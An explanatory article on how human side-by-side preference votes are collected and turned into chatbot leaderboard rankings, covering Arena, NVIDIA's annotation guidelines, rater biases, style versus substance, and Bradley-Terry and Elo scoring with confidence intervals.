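# Human side-by-side preference evaluation of language models: how it works, what it costs, and how style and substance get mixed

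## What side-by-side evaluation is and where it came from

Side-by-side preference evaluation measures language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by asking people to compare their answers. A rater reads two models' answers to the same prompt and votes for the better one, or marks them as tied or both bad. Researchers use thousands or millions of these votes to calculate win rates (the share of comparisons a model wins) and rank the models.

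Suppose someone in London asks two language models for a short note inviting a colleague in Tokyo to a call at 10 a.m. London time on 14 July, with the Tokyo time included. One model writes two friendly sentences that correctly put the call at 6 p.m. in Tokyo. The other writes a longer note with a subject line, a warm greeting, a bulleted agenda, a small table of time zones and a closing line about looking forward to the conversation. The longer note puts the call at 7 p.m. because it uses the nine-hour winter time difference instead of the eight-hour summer one. In a side-by-side evaluation, a person has to decide which note is better.

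A rater who checks the time will probably pick the short note, since the long one would have the colleague dialling in an hour late. Raters who don't check may well pick the long one because it looks like more work went into it. Some would notice the mistake and still pick the long note, since they could fix it by changing one digit. That choice is reasonable, which is partly why votes are hard to interpret.

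### Why there is no answer key

Only one part of the request, the time in Tokyo, has a right answer. A hundred people could write a hundred good notes with hardly a sentence in common, so nobody can list the acceptable ones in advance for a program to check against. The same is true of much of what people want from chatbots, such as advice, explanations and drafts.

For a long time researchers worked around this by counting matching words. BLEU, a metric that IBM researchers introduced in 2002 for machine translation, compares the machine's output with a human translation, called the reference. For each length from one to four words, it calculates the fraction of word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference. The score is the geometric mean of those four fractions, with a penalty for output shorter than the reference. ROUGE, a family of summarization metrics introduced in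 2004, mostly measures instead how much of the reference appears in the output.

The Tokyo call shows the weakness of word overlap. If the reference is "The call is at 6 p.m. Tokyo time", the wrong sentence "The call is at 7 p.m. Tokyo time" shares seven of its eight words with it, while the correct sentence "We speak at 18:00 your time" shares two of its six. Word overlap works better in translation, where misleading scores like these average out over thousands of sentences and the source sentence determines much of the wording, whereas an open request determines very little of it.

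The other option is to use only questions that have an answer key. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, GSM-8K has school arithmetic problems, and HumanEval has programming tasks that are graded by running the model's code against test cases. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, acknowledge that fixed-answer benchmarks like these dominate partly because they are cheap and anyone can repeat them. They object that the questions leave out the flexible back-and-forth of real use, and that for many complex tasks nobody can establish a right answer. A fixed set of questions can also leak into the text that developers train models on, so a high score may reflect memory. Codeforces, a programming contest, avoids the leak by setting new problems every week, but those problems still need an answer key, which a task like the note to Tokyo doesn't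 have.

### Choosing is easier than scoring

Human raters need a consistent standard to score responses out of ten. Two raters may give the same response a seven and a nine, and one rater's scoring can drift over an afternoon. Chiang and colleagues say they ask users of their voting site only to pick the better of two responses because it is hard to set a grading rubric that so many people would apply alike.

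Choosing between two samples also cancels some of the noise in a judge's ratings. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone considered a judge who compares two samples of handwriting in an unusually generous mood. The judge sees a little more excellence than usual in both, so their order need not change, whereas a mark out of ten would reflect the full effect of the mood.

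A vote carries less information than an honest, consistent score would. It doesn't record whether the preferred response won narrowly or easily, or whether it was any good. A "both are bad" button recovers a little of this information.

### From handwriting to chatbots

Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that no instrument can measure, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings. Judges are inconsistent, and may change their verdict when shown the same pair twice. Thurstone used this inconsistency to measure how far apart two samples are on a judge's internal scale. If one sample beats the other 55% of the time, they must be close together, and if it wins 99% of the time, they must be far apart.

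In the simplest version of the law, which assumes that the perceived quality of every sample fluctuates by the same amount, the distance between two samples is

S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 × x₁₂

Here x₁₂ is the point on the standard normal curve that corresponds to the first sample's share of wins. A sample that wins 76% of its comparisons has an x₁₂ of about 0.71, which puts it one unit above its rival. The unit is the standard deviation of the fluctuations in a single sample's perceived quality. Thurstone, in *The Measurement of Value*, calls this unit "frankly subjective" but notes that the method still allows formal consistency checks. For instance, the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C should equal the distance from A to C.

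Thurstone's law originally applied to one judge making many comparisons. Pooling the verdicts of many judges required a further assumption, which Thurstone thought safe unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". That exception matters a good deal for chatbots, because if half the raters love bulleted agendas and the other half hate them, a single quality score for such an agenda doesn't describe either group's opinion.

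In 1952, the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model that most chatbot rankings now use. It gives each competitor one strength number and calculates the chance that one beats another from the difference between their strengths. Their paper, "The rank analysis of incomplete block designs" (cited in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Bradley Terry model*), dealt with experiments in which each judge compares only some of the items. Food tasting was an early use. In September 1952, Bradley presented *Some Statistical Methods in Taste & Quality Evaluation* to a joint meeting of biometricians and horticultural scientists at Cornell, hoping to introduce new statistical procedures to people who run taste tests. Agresti (1992) also explained the model with a tasting example, in which tasters compare brands of chardonnay two at a time.

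Machine translation researchers brought side-by-side comparisons into language technology. From 2007, the organisers of WMT, an annual translation contest, had people rank several systems' translations of the same sentence, and they could then break each ranking into pairs. In 2017, however, WMT adopted scores from 0 to 100 as its main human measure. Pairwise choice suits a crowd with no common standard, but organisers can use scores instead if they can train their judges or correct statistically for harsh and lenient ones.

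Around 2020, developers of language models began to use comparisons on a larger scale, and to train models as well as evaluate them. Researchers at OpenAI had people pick the better of two summaries, trained a model to predict those picks, and used the predictions to train a summariser. They then ran new comparisons to see whether people preferred its summaries to ones by human writers. OpenAI and Anthropic applied the same approach to general-purpose assistants in 2022.

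### The public voting site

Until 2023, most of this work happened inside individual organisations. That spring, in *Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) announced a website where anyone could type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote. New chatbots were appearing every week, and the team had no scalable way to rank them. The site grew out of a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, and its team had recently released its own chatbot, Vicuna. The site, now called Arena, received 4,700 valid votes in roughly its first week. By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models from some 90,000 users.

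LMSYS, the research collective that ran Chatbot Arena, moved it to its own site in September 2024, saying in *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) that the project was mature enough to stand alone. The site became LMArena, and then Arena on 28 January 2026. The company that now runs it dropped "LM", which stood for language models, because people were also using the site to judge other kinds of output. At the time, the company reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries.

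In June 2026, chief executive Anastasios Angelopoulos reported in *$100M in eight months* that the site had recorded more than 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, and had over 10 million visitors a month. That is about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, so most conversations don't lead to a vote. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major AI lab uses the leaderboard.

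Only part of the total counts toward the ranking of text chatbots, because Arena keeps separate boards for images, video, web development and other uses. On 22 November 2026 Arena (2026) listed 427 models on its text board, with 9,241,799 votes. Gemini 4 Carbon led with a score of 1,527, seven points ahead of the next model. Vicuna, which had topped the first leaderboard in 2023, ranked 393rd in its 13-billion-parameter version. The votes average about a hundred for each of the 90,951 possible pairs, but they are spread unevenly because Arena's designers chose to concentrate them on closely matched models. A ranking on this scale is possible because Bradley and Terry's method doesn't require every pair to be compared.

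### Annotators, experts and volunteers

Much side-by-side evaluation uses paid raters who follow written guidelines, rather than votes from a public website. The organiser, either the developer or a firm it hires, chooses the prompts and defines "better". The guidelines might require raters to check every fact before they consider tone, in which case the short note to Tokyo ought to win every time. The organiser can also train the raters and drop careless ones. The results measure how well answers meet the organiser's standard, which may not match what users want.

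Domain experts are the natural choice when only a specialist could spot the mistake. A doctor can see that a dose is wrong, and a programmer can see that code will fail on an empty file. Experts cost more and are harder to find, so organisers tend to collect fewer votes from them.

Public volunteers write their own prompts and judge the answers by their own standards. Arena's *FAQ* describes a mix of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. They know best what they wanted from a prompt. But people often ask a question because they don't know the answer, which makes it hard for them to notice errors, such as a reply that gives the time in Tokyo an hour off.

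The settings also differ in how much of the data each person supplies. Chiang and colleagues compared Arena's votes with a dataset Anthropic had collected to train assistants. Anthropic's dataset had 338,704 conversations from 143 people, or nearly 2,400 each, all in one language. Arena's had 243,329 conversations from 90,051 people, fewer than three each, in 149 languages. A few unusual raters could noticeably skew the Anthropic data. One person's quirks matter much less in Arena's data, though averaging over many people would not reduce the effect of a taste that most visitors share.

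### Measuring with votes and training on them

Votes can measure an existing model, but developers also use them in training to change the model. They typically fit a reward model, which scores an answer by predicting how much people will like it, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher.

The same vote can be used for both evaluation and training. Arena tells visitors in *How It Works* that their votes shape the public leaderboards and that it shares some of their feedback with developers "to help them build better models". If raters are misled by the 7 p.m. note, the model that wrote it ranks higher than it should, and training on those votes pushes the next model towards writing more notes like it.

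### Style and substance

Style is how an answer presents its content, including its length, formatting, tone and how confident it sounds. Substance is whether the answer is correct, complete and fit for the request. The greeting and the bullets in the long note are style, and the wrong hour is a fault of substance.

People disagree about where style ends and substance begins, and many cases are unclear. Numbered steps are formatting, but a cook will find a numbered recipe more useful than the same words in a paragraph. In a letter of condolence, tone is most of what the writer asked for. Expressed confidence can also carry information. "Probably 6 p.m., but check" is a different claim from "6 p.m.", and a better one if the model is unsure. LMArena has described its research as breaking preference down into tone, helpfulness, formatting and emotional resonance, which also don't divide neatly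 into style and substance.

Thurstone's first requirement for any comparison was to specify the attribute being judged. Public voting drops this requirement. Arena asks visitors which answer best fits their needs, and each visitor decides how to weigh, for example, an agenda's tidy layout against a wrong time in it.

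## How a comparison is run, from prompt to recorded vote

Arena lets its visitors choose both the prompt and the standard of judgement. NVIDIA, the chip company, instead paid annotators to judge answers to other people's prompts by written criteria, with three to five annotators on each pair. This produced a public collection of 40,476 judged pairs of answers for training reward models. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) published the guidelines along with the data in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which makes it a good example of a laboratory study to compare with Arena.

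### Who writes the prompt

Arena doesn't suggest prompts. Chiang and colleagues expected that letting people use models for free and ask anything would attract users and produce varied prompts. In their January 2024 data, conversations averaged 1.3 turns, where a turn is one message and its reply, so at least 70% of conversations ended after one turn.

Arena's visitors can ask anything, and many ask the same thing. If thousands of them paste in a riddle from social media, a model that knows the riddle gains thousands of easy wins. Arena therefore computes a fingerprint of each prompt to count how often it appears. For the most repeated 0.5% of prompts, it keeps a limited number of votes and discards the rest, which removes around 10% of all votes, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Arena also filters out requests for pictures sent to the text board by mistake, since they are little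 use for judging how well a model writes.

NVIDIA took its prompts from ShareGPT and WildChat-1M, two public collections of real chatbot conversations. Annotators skipped any prompt that asked for medical, legal or financial advice, contained personal information, or needed knowledge of events after July 2024. These exclusions make the work safer and easier to check, but the results can't show which model gives better medical advice. The annotators also hadn't written the prompts. Someone judging the two notes to Tokyo could look up the time difference, but wouldn't know whether the colleague was an old friend or a senior manager, so they couldn't tell how warm the greeting should be.

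### Which two models answer

The visitor has no say in which models appear. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy last updated on 30 April 2026, sets out how the site chooses them:

- At least one of the two models must be publicly available.
- At least 20% of comparisons must be between two public models.
- Public models typically have an equal chance of selection, though Arena can raise the chance for new or leading ones.
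- A model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before Arena lists its score.

Under Arena's rules, up to 80% of comparisons can include an unreleased model that a developer is testing under a code name. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it finishes the test and publishes the score whatever the result.

Pairs of models that appear more often than others could have too much influence on the scores. Arena corrects for this by weighting each vote in inverse proportion to how often its pair appears. If one pair comes up four times as often as another, each of its votes counts a quarter as much. Weighting doesn't make up for missing votes, so a model that appears rarely still has an uncertain score. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical study of Arena, found that the site had sampled closed models, whose developers keep the model weights private, at higher rates.

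In 2024 Arena's designers proposed a more selective method, which favoured the pairs of models where one more vote would reduce the uncertainty most. In a simulation based on real votes, estimating the win rates between pairs to a set precision took 6,800 votes with random selection and 4,400 with the selective method. Estimating the models' overall scores took 17,200 and 16,400 votes respectively, a reduction of only 5%. A leaderboard depends mainly on the overall scores, so Arena probably loses little by choosing public models almost evenly.

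### How the answers appear

Raters judge a model together with its setup. Arena lets a developer choose a system prompt, a set of standing instructions the model receives before the visitor's message. A developer could use it to ask for short answers or plenty of bullet points.

Formatting can also depend on how the organiser connects to the model. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, runs a rival leaderboard inside its own chat application. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes how two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, didn't consistently use Markdown, the plain-text codes that a chat page turns into headings and bullets. Scale AI showed their answers unaltered, and both models tended to rank low. When it adjusted the scores for formatting alone, o3 rose from ninth to fifth. Some of o3's losses therefore probably came from how its answers looked, and it might do better in an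 application that asks it for Markdown.

Response speed may also affect votes. The French government's voting site, compar:IA, shows both answers at the same time, once the models have finished. *compar:IA* (2026) warns that waiting may still affect how much attention people pay, and that a fast answer may seem more fluent or reliable. Scale AI, which displays both answers as the models write them, found, however, that its users tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load, even after it controlled for length and formatting. The company suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but accepts that something it didn't measure could explain the result.

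This is a particular problem for reasoning models, which work through a question before they answer. If the page hides that work, the user notices only the delay. When Scale AI adjusted its leaderboard for loading time alone, the "thinking" version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 fell from second to seventh, while the ordinary version fell from second to fourth. It's hard to know whether that adjustment is fair, because people may have preferred the slower version for better answers produced by the extra reasoning, rather than for the wait itself, and the adjustment would then remove some of the credit for those answers. Scale AI did find that thinking helped on harder prompts, but most of its users' prompts weren't hard.

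A visitor can also continue the conversation before voting. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains that the same two models answer any follow-up messages until the visitor votes, after which the site picks new ones. Someone unsure about the notes to Tokyo could ask both models to check the time, and the model that wrote 7 p.m. might correct itself. The vote would then partly reward the correction, but the totals would not show this, so it helps if the organiser records the number of turns. compar:IA records whether a vote followed one message or several, and *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) uses that record to check whether style has a different effect in longer conversations.

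NVIDIA's annotators read the earlier turns of a conversation but judged only the last reply. To avoid using text written by ChatGPT, the company had replaced the chatbot's earlier replies with ones from other models, so the user's next message could refer to text that was no longer there. Wang and colleagues checked around a hundred of these conversations by hand before annotation started and judged the problem rare.

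### Left and right

Position bias is a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears on the page. Evaluators usually guard against it by placing the answers in random order. Suppose two models are equally good, but raters pick the left-hand answer 55% of the time. A model that always appeared on the left would win 55% of its comparisons and look better. If each model appears on the left half the time, both win 50%. The bias still affects individual votes, but it no longer favours either model.

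People usually show only a small bias towards an answer's position, and it doesn't always favour the same position. In an experiment described in *PRISM-X* (2026), people ranked four answers shown in random order, so each position should have received 25% of the first places. The first three positions received 24.1%, 23.2% and 24.1%, and the last received 28.6%. The researchers suggest that this fits the way people look at pages laid out for reading from left to right. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of how well models handle social situations in role play, the second answer received 43.63% of votes and the first received 39.23%. NVIDIA's annotators showed almost no bias, averaging −0.003 on a scale from −3 for the first answer to 3 for the second.

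Arena found that votes leaned towards the response on the left in a new kind of comparison. Since March 2026, it has converted 10% of its direct chats, in which a user talks to one chosen model, into comparisons between two randomly selected models. After voting, the user returns to the direct chat. These votes have counted towards the leaderboards since 12 May 2026. They add longer and harder prompts, with more coding, and come with the context of a real conversation.

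The votes favoured the left-hand model, and also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns. Arena can correct for either effect without knowing its cause. A plausible cause of the second is that the user had originally chosen that company's model, and another model from the same company may continue in a similar way.

Arena corrected for both effects by adding two terms to the difference in strengths that its Bradley-Terry model uses. Written in the usual way for such terms, the difference becomes

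D = S_left − S_right + p + c × (k_left − k_right)

Here p is the advantage of being on the left in a converted chat, and c is the advantage of coming from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. For each model, k is 1 if it comes from that company and 0 if it doesn't. If both models come from that company, the company advantage cancels out. The calculation estimates p, c and the models' strengths together from the votes, so neither advantage counts toward a model's strength.

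The company term accounts for an imbalance that random placement can't remove. Random placement gives every model its share of turns on the left, but a company whose models are popular in direct chats would still get the same-company advantage more often than its competitors. The term is limited because a single value of c treats the advantage as equally large for every company.

Scale AI has a similar problem, because one of its two models is always the one the user was already talking to, and it also includes a term for this. It lets users skip a comparison before they see either answer, so the decision to skip can't depend on the answers. Arena discards converted chats in which the user votes to skip, so only votes for one model or the other remain. If people skip mainly when the answers are equally good, the remaining votes will exaggerate the differences between the models.

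### What counts as better

Arena's visitors have only their own needs to go by, while NVIDIA's annotators had much more to do before they reached a preference. They rated each answer from 1 to 5 on five scales:

- correctness and completeness
- coherence and clarity
- how simple or complex the language was
- how succinct or wordy it was
- overall helpfulness

The annotators also ticked boxes for particular faults, such as incorrect information or repetition, and wrote 50 to 250 words justifying each helpfulness rating without mentioning the other answer. Then they compared the two answers and explained their preference in 10 to 50 words. They could check facts with a search engine, but the guidelines banned chatbots.

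An annotator who worked through this list for the long note to Tokyo would have to consider whether the note contained any errors, and should find the mistake. The separate scale for wordiness also lets annotators record that the note is long without counting its length in its favor. Annotators may still not look up the time difference, but they are less likely to vote based on a quick glance.

*SocialArena* also used detailed criteria and required a justification for every preference. The longer answer won only 51.05% of comparisons, close to chance. It's unclear how much the criteria contributed to this result, because role-play answers are short and the two in a pair usually had similar lengths.

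Criteria can also include style. NVIDIA told its code annotators to consider whether a program had enough explanatory comments and followed established coding conventions, as well as whether it worked. A reward model trained only on their preferences reached 54.8% accuracy on the coding part of JudgeBench, a test where only correctness counts. Wang and colleagues suspect that the mismatch in criteria partly explains the low score. The annotators' standard was reasonable for code that people would have to read and maintain, but it was a poor guide to which program would pass a test.

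### Recording the verdict

Arena offers four buttons: the first answer is better, the second is better, tie, or both are bad. Scale AI replaces "tie" with "both good". NVIDIA's annotators could choose "slightly better", "better" or "much better" for either answer, and each choice was recorded as a number from −3 to 3. They could not choose a tie, but they could mark both answers as invalid.

NVIDIA combined the scores into one verdict per pair by keeping the three that agreed most and rounding their average. If four annotators gave −2, −2, −1 and 3, the company would drop the 3, average the others to −1.67 and record −2, meaning the first answer was better. Pairs could end up tied if the scores averaged close to zero. NVIDIA discarded a pair if any annotator marked the answers as invalid, or if the three closest scores were more than two points apart.

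Wang and colleagues took a wide gap as a sign that the task was too subjective or that some annotators had missed something important. Discarding the pair makes sense if someone made a mistake, but if the annotators wanted different things from the answer, discarding the pair makes them look more united than they were.

Graded verdicts also depend on who is grading. NVIDIA hired Scale AI for the general, science and code prompts, and Translated, a translation company, for the multilingual ones. Scale AI's annotators most often rated one response "better", while the multilingual verdicts clustered around a tie. The companies may have trained their annotators differently, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so most responses were about equally good. Either way, it would be risky to assume that "much better" means the same thing in both groups.

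On Arena, normally only one visitor votes on each pair of answers. A mistaken vote stays in the data unless a filter removes it, and the site relies on many other votes to outweigh it.

### Hiding the names

Arena hides the models' names until after the vote. This blinding stops voters from judging a model by its reputation, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out. Visitors can also choose two named models to compare, but Arena doesn't count those votes, or any others cast after the voter has seen the names, towards its rankings.

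A visitor can get around blinding by asking "What is your name?" At first, Arena removed any conversation that contained a name such as GPT, Claude or OpenAI, which could also remove an innocent question about OpenAI's finances. In July 2025 it described a filter that uses a language model to identify prompts meant to reveal which model is answering. Arena removes the votes this filter flags, fewer than 4% of the total, along with the associated conversations.

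No filter can stop people from recognising a model's habits. Regular visitors see the names after every vote, so they can learn which model often uses tables and which one opens with a compliment. That may lead an enthusiast to favour a familiar model without meaning to. It also makes deliberate cheating possible. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) studies this threat and possible defences.

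### Careless and dishonest voters

Some visitors vote without fully reading both answers. *compar:IA* notes that some may rely on length, tone or formatting, and that the opening of an answer can influence the verdict too much. A visitor who reads only the first line of each note to Tokyo would miss the time of the call. The site has no way to measure how closely people read, so it can't reliably remove these votes individually.

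Patterns across many votes are easier to spot. Chiang and colleagues designed a test that compares each vote with earlier votes on the same two models. It produces a p-value, a number that is small when the earlier votes make the new one look surprising. One surprising vote means little, since anyone can prefer an underdog now and then. The test therefore combines a user's p-values into a single total:

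M = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pⱼ)

A user's total grows quickly if they keep casting surprising votes. Arena's designers proposed checking the total at five points in a user's first 100 votes and flagging the user if it was higher than ordinary voting would plausibly produce. The points would be random so that a cheat couldn't behave well just for the checks.

The designers tried the test on 25 ordinary users and 25 bad users, whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless. One of the bad users, for example, typed "hi" a hundred times. With a strict threshold, the test flagged 13 of the bad users and one ordinary user. With a looser threshold, it flagged 21 of the bad users and eight ordinary ones. The designers found that the bad users the test missed behaved normally some of the time.

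The test may also remove good voters, because it measures how unusual someone's votes are but not why they are unusual. A specialist who often notices errors that most visitors miss could look much like someone clicking at random.

In September 2025, Arena added a leaderboard filter for users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. In January 2026, it began applying its filters more consistently across all votes and reported that the rankings barely changed, though it warned that scores based on fewer votes could move more. Scale AI tries to prevent some anomalous voting by allowing only verified users to take part, with one account each.

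## From votes to scores and rankings

The simplest way to summarise votes is with a win rate, but some votes are ties and most models face more than one rival.

### How ties and opponents change a win rate

Suppose model A wins 45 of 100 comparisons with model B, loses 30 and ties 25. Organisers handle ties in three common ways, and each gives A a different win rate.

| What happens to a tie | Calculation | A's win rate |
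|---|---|---|
| It counts as no win | 45 ÷ 100 | 45% |
| It counts as half a win | (45 + 12.5) ÷ 100 | 57.5% |
| The organiser leaves it out | 45 ÷ 75 | 60% |

A's developer could advertise 60%, B's developer could reply that A wins less than half the time, and both would be reporting the votes accurately. The organiser also has to decide how to count "both are bad" votes. Treating them as ties makes sense for a ranking, since neither model won, but it hides how often both failed.

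The choice of opponents can matter even more. Say A beats a weak model 80% of the time and a strong one 40% of the time. If A has 90 comparisons with the weak model and 10 with the strong one, its overall win rate will be about 76%. If it has 10 with the weak model and 90 with the strong one, its win rate will be about 44%.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends measuring every model against the same baseline opponent. That works well for a handful of models of similar quality, unless the baseline is so much weaker that they all beat it nearly every time and their win rates barely differ. A leaderboard with hundreds of models, from very weak to very strong, needs another method.

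### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model estimates all the competitors' strengths together, so a win over a strong opponent is worth more than a win over a weak one. If b is a model's strength, the chance that model i beats model j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(bᵢ − bⱼ)))

Equal strengths give a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

The gap between two models' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that one beats the other. If A beats B 60% of the time, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the gap is 0.405. If B also beats C 60% of the time, the gaps add up to 0.811 and the odds multiply to 2.25. The scores therefore predict that A will beat C 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared them.

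To estimate the strengths, a program runs a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Each vote becomes a row of numbers, with 1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all the others. The outcome is 1 if the left-hand model won and 0 if it lost. The program then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. If all votes count equally, each model's expected number of wins at these strengths matches its actual number.

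Adding the same amount to every model's strength changes none of the predictions, so the organiser has to fix one model's score, or the average, at some chosen number. A score of 1,527 therefore has meaning only relative to the other models' scores. The votes also have to link all the models, directly or through other models, for their scores to be comparable. A model that has never lost has no finite strength estimate, because a higher estimate always fits its record slightly better.

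Leaderboards usually convert strengths to the scale used for chess ratings, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. One unit of strength equals 400/ln 10 points, or about 174.

| Lead in points | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 7 | 51% |
| 20 | 53% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The top model on Arena's text board led the next model by seven points in November 2026. With that lead, it would win about 51 of every 100 comparisons between the two, a difference few users would notice.

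### Why Arena stopped using Elo

Arena's early rankings used Elo ratings, the system that chess made famous. Elo uses the same curve to turn a rating gap into an expected result, but it updates the ratings after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. K sets how far one game can move a rating.

Suppose two models start with Elo ratings of 1,000, K is 32, and each wins one vote. After the first vote, the winner rises to 1,016 and the loser falls to 984. The first winner now has a 55% chance of winning the next vote, so losing it lowers its rating by 17.5 points to about 998.5 and raises the other model's to about 1,001.5. The model that won last finishes about three points ahead, though the two have identical records. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once gives them equal scores.

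Giving recent games more influence is useful in chess because players improve and decline. A given version of a language model normally stays the same, so the order of its votes shouldn't matter. Arena switched to Bradley-Terry in December 2023, according to Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips*. Chiang and colleagues say they switched because Bradley-Terry is better for statistical estimation.

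One way to make Elo scores depend less on the order of the votes is to shuffle the votes many times and average the results. In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024) at the University of Michigan averaged over 10,000 shuffles. When they repeated the procedure, two models came out in a different order.

### Comparing rating systems

The Michigan researchers tested Elo and Bradley-Terry alongside Glicko and a Markov chain method. Glicko extends Elo by tracking how uncertain each model's rating is. This uncertainty shrinks as the model enters more comparisons. In the Markov chain method, imaginary walkers move between models, usually to the winner of a comparison, so the best models get the most visits.

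The researchers used 244,978 Arena comparisons of 57 models, some with fewer than 1,000 comparisons and some with more than 30,000. They looked for triples in which model A usually beat model B and B usually beat model C, then checked whether the final ranking kept them in that order. They also fitted each system to three-quarters of the data and used it to predict how many times each model would win in the remaining quarter. They scored these predictions with F1, where 1 is perfect.

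| System | Triples kept in order | F1 on unseen comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 77% | 0.82 |
| Elo | 68% | 0.90 |
| Glicko | 57% | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51% | 0.77 |

On a smaller dataset, where 11 models had about 500 comparisons each, all four systems scored 0.87 or 0.88. The choice of system therefore matters most when some models have far more votes than others. Daynauth and colleagues recommend Glicko for large, uneven datasets and Bradley-Terry for most others. They advise against Elo despite its high F1, because its results depend heavily on K and the order of the votes.

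They worry mainly that Bradley-Terry could rank a new model too high after a few lucky wins. That is a good reason not to trust a score on its own, but it's less of a problem if the leaderboard also shows how uncertain the score is, as Arena's does, and waits for at least 1,000 votes.

Elo's high F1 also didn't carry over to another test. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) went through three sets of Arena votes in order and predicted each vote before using it to update the ratings. Glicko-2, Bradley-Terry and TrueSkill were about equally accurate, while Elo was typically 3.6 percentage points behind. The two studies measured different things, since the Michigan team predicted totals rather than individual votes. Tang's team also used a version of Bradley-Terry that updates after every vote, unlike the full fit on Arena. Neither study gives Arena a strong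 reason to switch from Bradley-Terry.

### How certain is a score?

Sixty wins in 100 votes is only a sample, and another 100 votes might produce 52 wins or 67. For two models, the standard error of the gap in strength is

√(1/wins + 1/losses) = √(1/60 + 1/40) = 0.204

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.400, on either side of the estimated gap of 0.405. In points, the gap is 70, plus or minus about 70, so the model that won 60 times could be barely ahead or about 140 points ahead.

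If one model beats another in 6,000 of 10,000 votes, the estimated gap between them is 70 points, with an interval of plus or minus 7. Collecting a hundred times as many votes makes the interval ten times narrower. Even 10,000 votes are only just enough to distinguish two models seven points apart.

For a plain win rate, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

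Here p is the win rate, n is the number of votes and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 60 wins in 100, the Wilson interval runs from 50.2% to 69.1%. It is better than the simpler textbook formula when the win rate is near 0% or 100%. If a model wins all of its first ten comparisons, the simpler formula gives 100% with no margin of error, while the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%.

A leaderboard has to work out intervals for hundreds of linked scores. Until July 2025, Arena did this by bootstrapping. It drew many random samples from its votes, recalculated the scores for each sample and measured how much they varied. It then switched to a closed-form method, which calculates the intervals directly from one fit. Arena found that the two methods agreed closely and that the new one took a fraction of the computing time. LMArena later published the code as a free package, Arena-Rank, which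 runs more than 30 times faster than the old software.

The direct calculation relies on what statisticians call a sandwich estimator:

variance = H⁻¹ G H⁻¹

H measures how sharply the fit gets worse as the strengths move away from their best values. G measures how much the votes vary in the direction they pull the strengths. Chiang and colleagues point out that, with enough votes, these intervals remain valid even if the Bradley-Terry formula is wrong. In that case, the intervals describe the uncertainty in the best-fitting strengths, which may still predict some pairs badly.

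### What reweighting changes

Arena weights votes so that frequently compared pairs don't dominate. This weighting also matters because the formula is never exactly right. If it were, any mix of pairs would produce the same strengths with enough votes.

Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, but A and C split their votes evenly. No set of strengths can match all three results, so the regression finds the best overall fit. If each pair has the same number of votes, A scores 47 points higher than C. If A and C meet eight times as often as the other pairs, their even record has more influence on the fit, and A's lead shrinks to 8 points. Arena's weighting brings the lead back to 47 points.

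The weighted score describes how a model would do if every pair on the board were compared equally often. The weighting stops Arena's choice of pairings from affecting the ranking, but it doesn't make 47 points the true answer. For someone choosing between A and C, their even head-to-head record is a better guide.

Weighting also makes the scores less certain, because a few votes on a rare pair can have a lot of influence. When Arena introduced its current weighting scheme in July 2025, the intervals widened and more models tied.

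### From intervals to ranks

In November 2025 Arena began to show a rank spread next to each model's position. The position, which Arena calls the raw rank, simply follows the order of the scores. The spread gives the best and worst ranks that the intervals allow:

- The best rank is 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval.
- The worst rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit.

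Here is the rule applied to three invented models.

| Model | Score | Interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 1,500 | 1,494–1,506 | 1 | 1–2 |
| Birch | 1,492 | 1,487–1,497 | 2 | 1–3 |
| Cedar | 1,484 | 1,478–1,490 | 3 | 2–3 |

Ash could be second, because Birch's upper limit of 1,497 is above Ash's lower limit of 1,494. Cedar can't be first, because Ash's whole interval lies above Cedar's. The rule that Chiang and colleagues described in 2024 reported only each model's best possible rank, so Ash and Birch would both have been first and Cedar second.

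Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, but that can be misleading. Ash and Cedar could each be second, so their rank spreads overlap, but the votes still separate them because their score intervals don't overlap.

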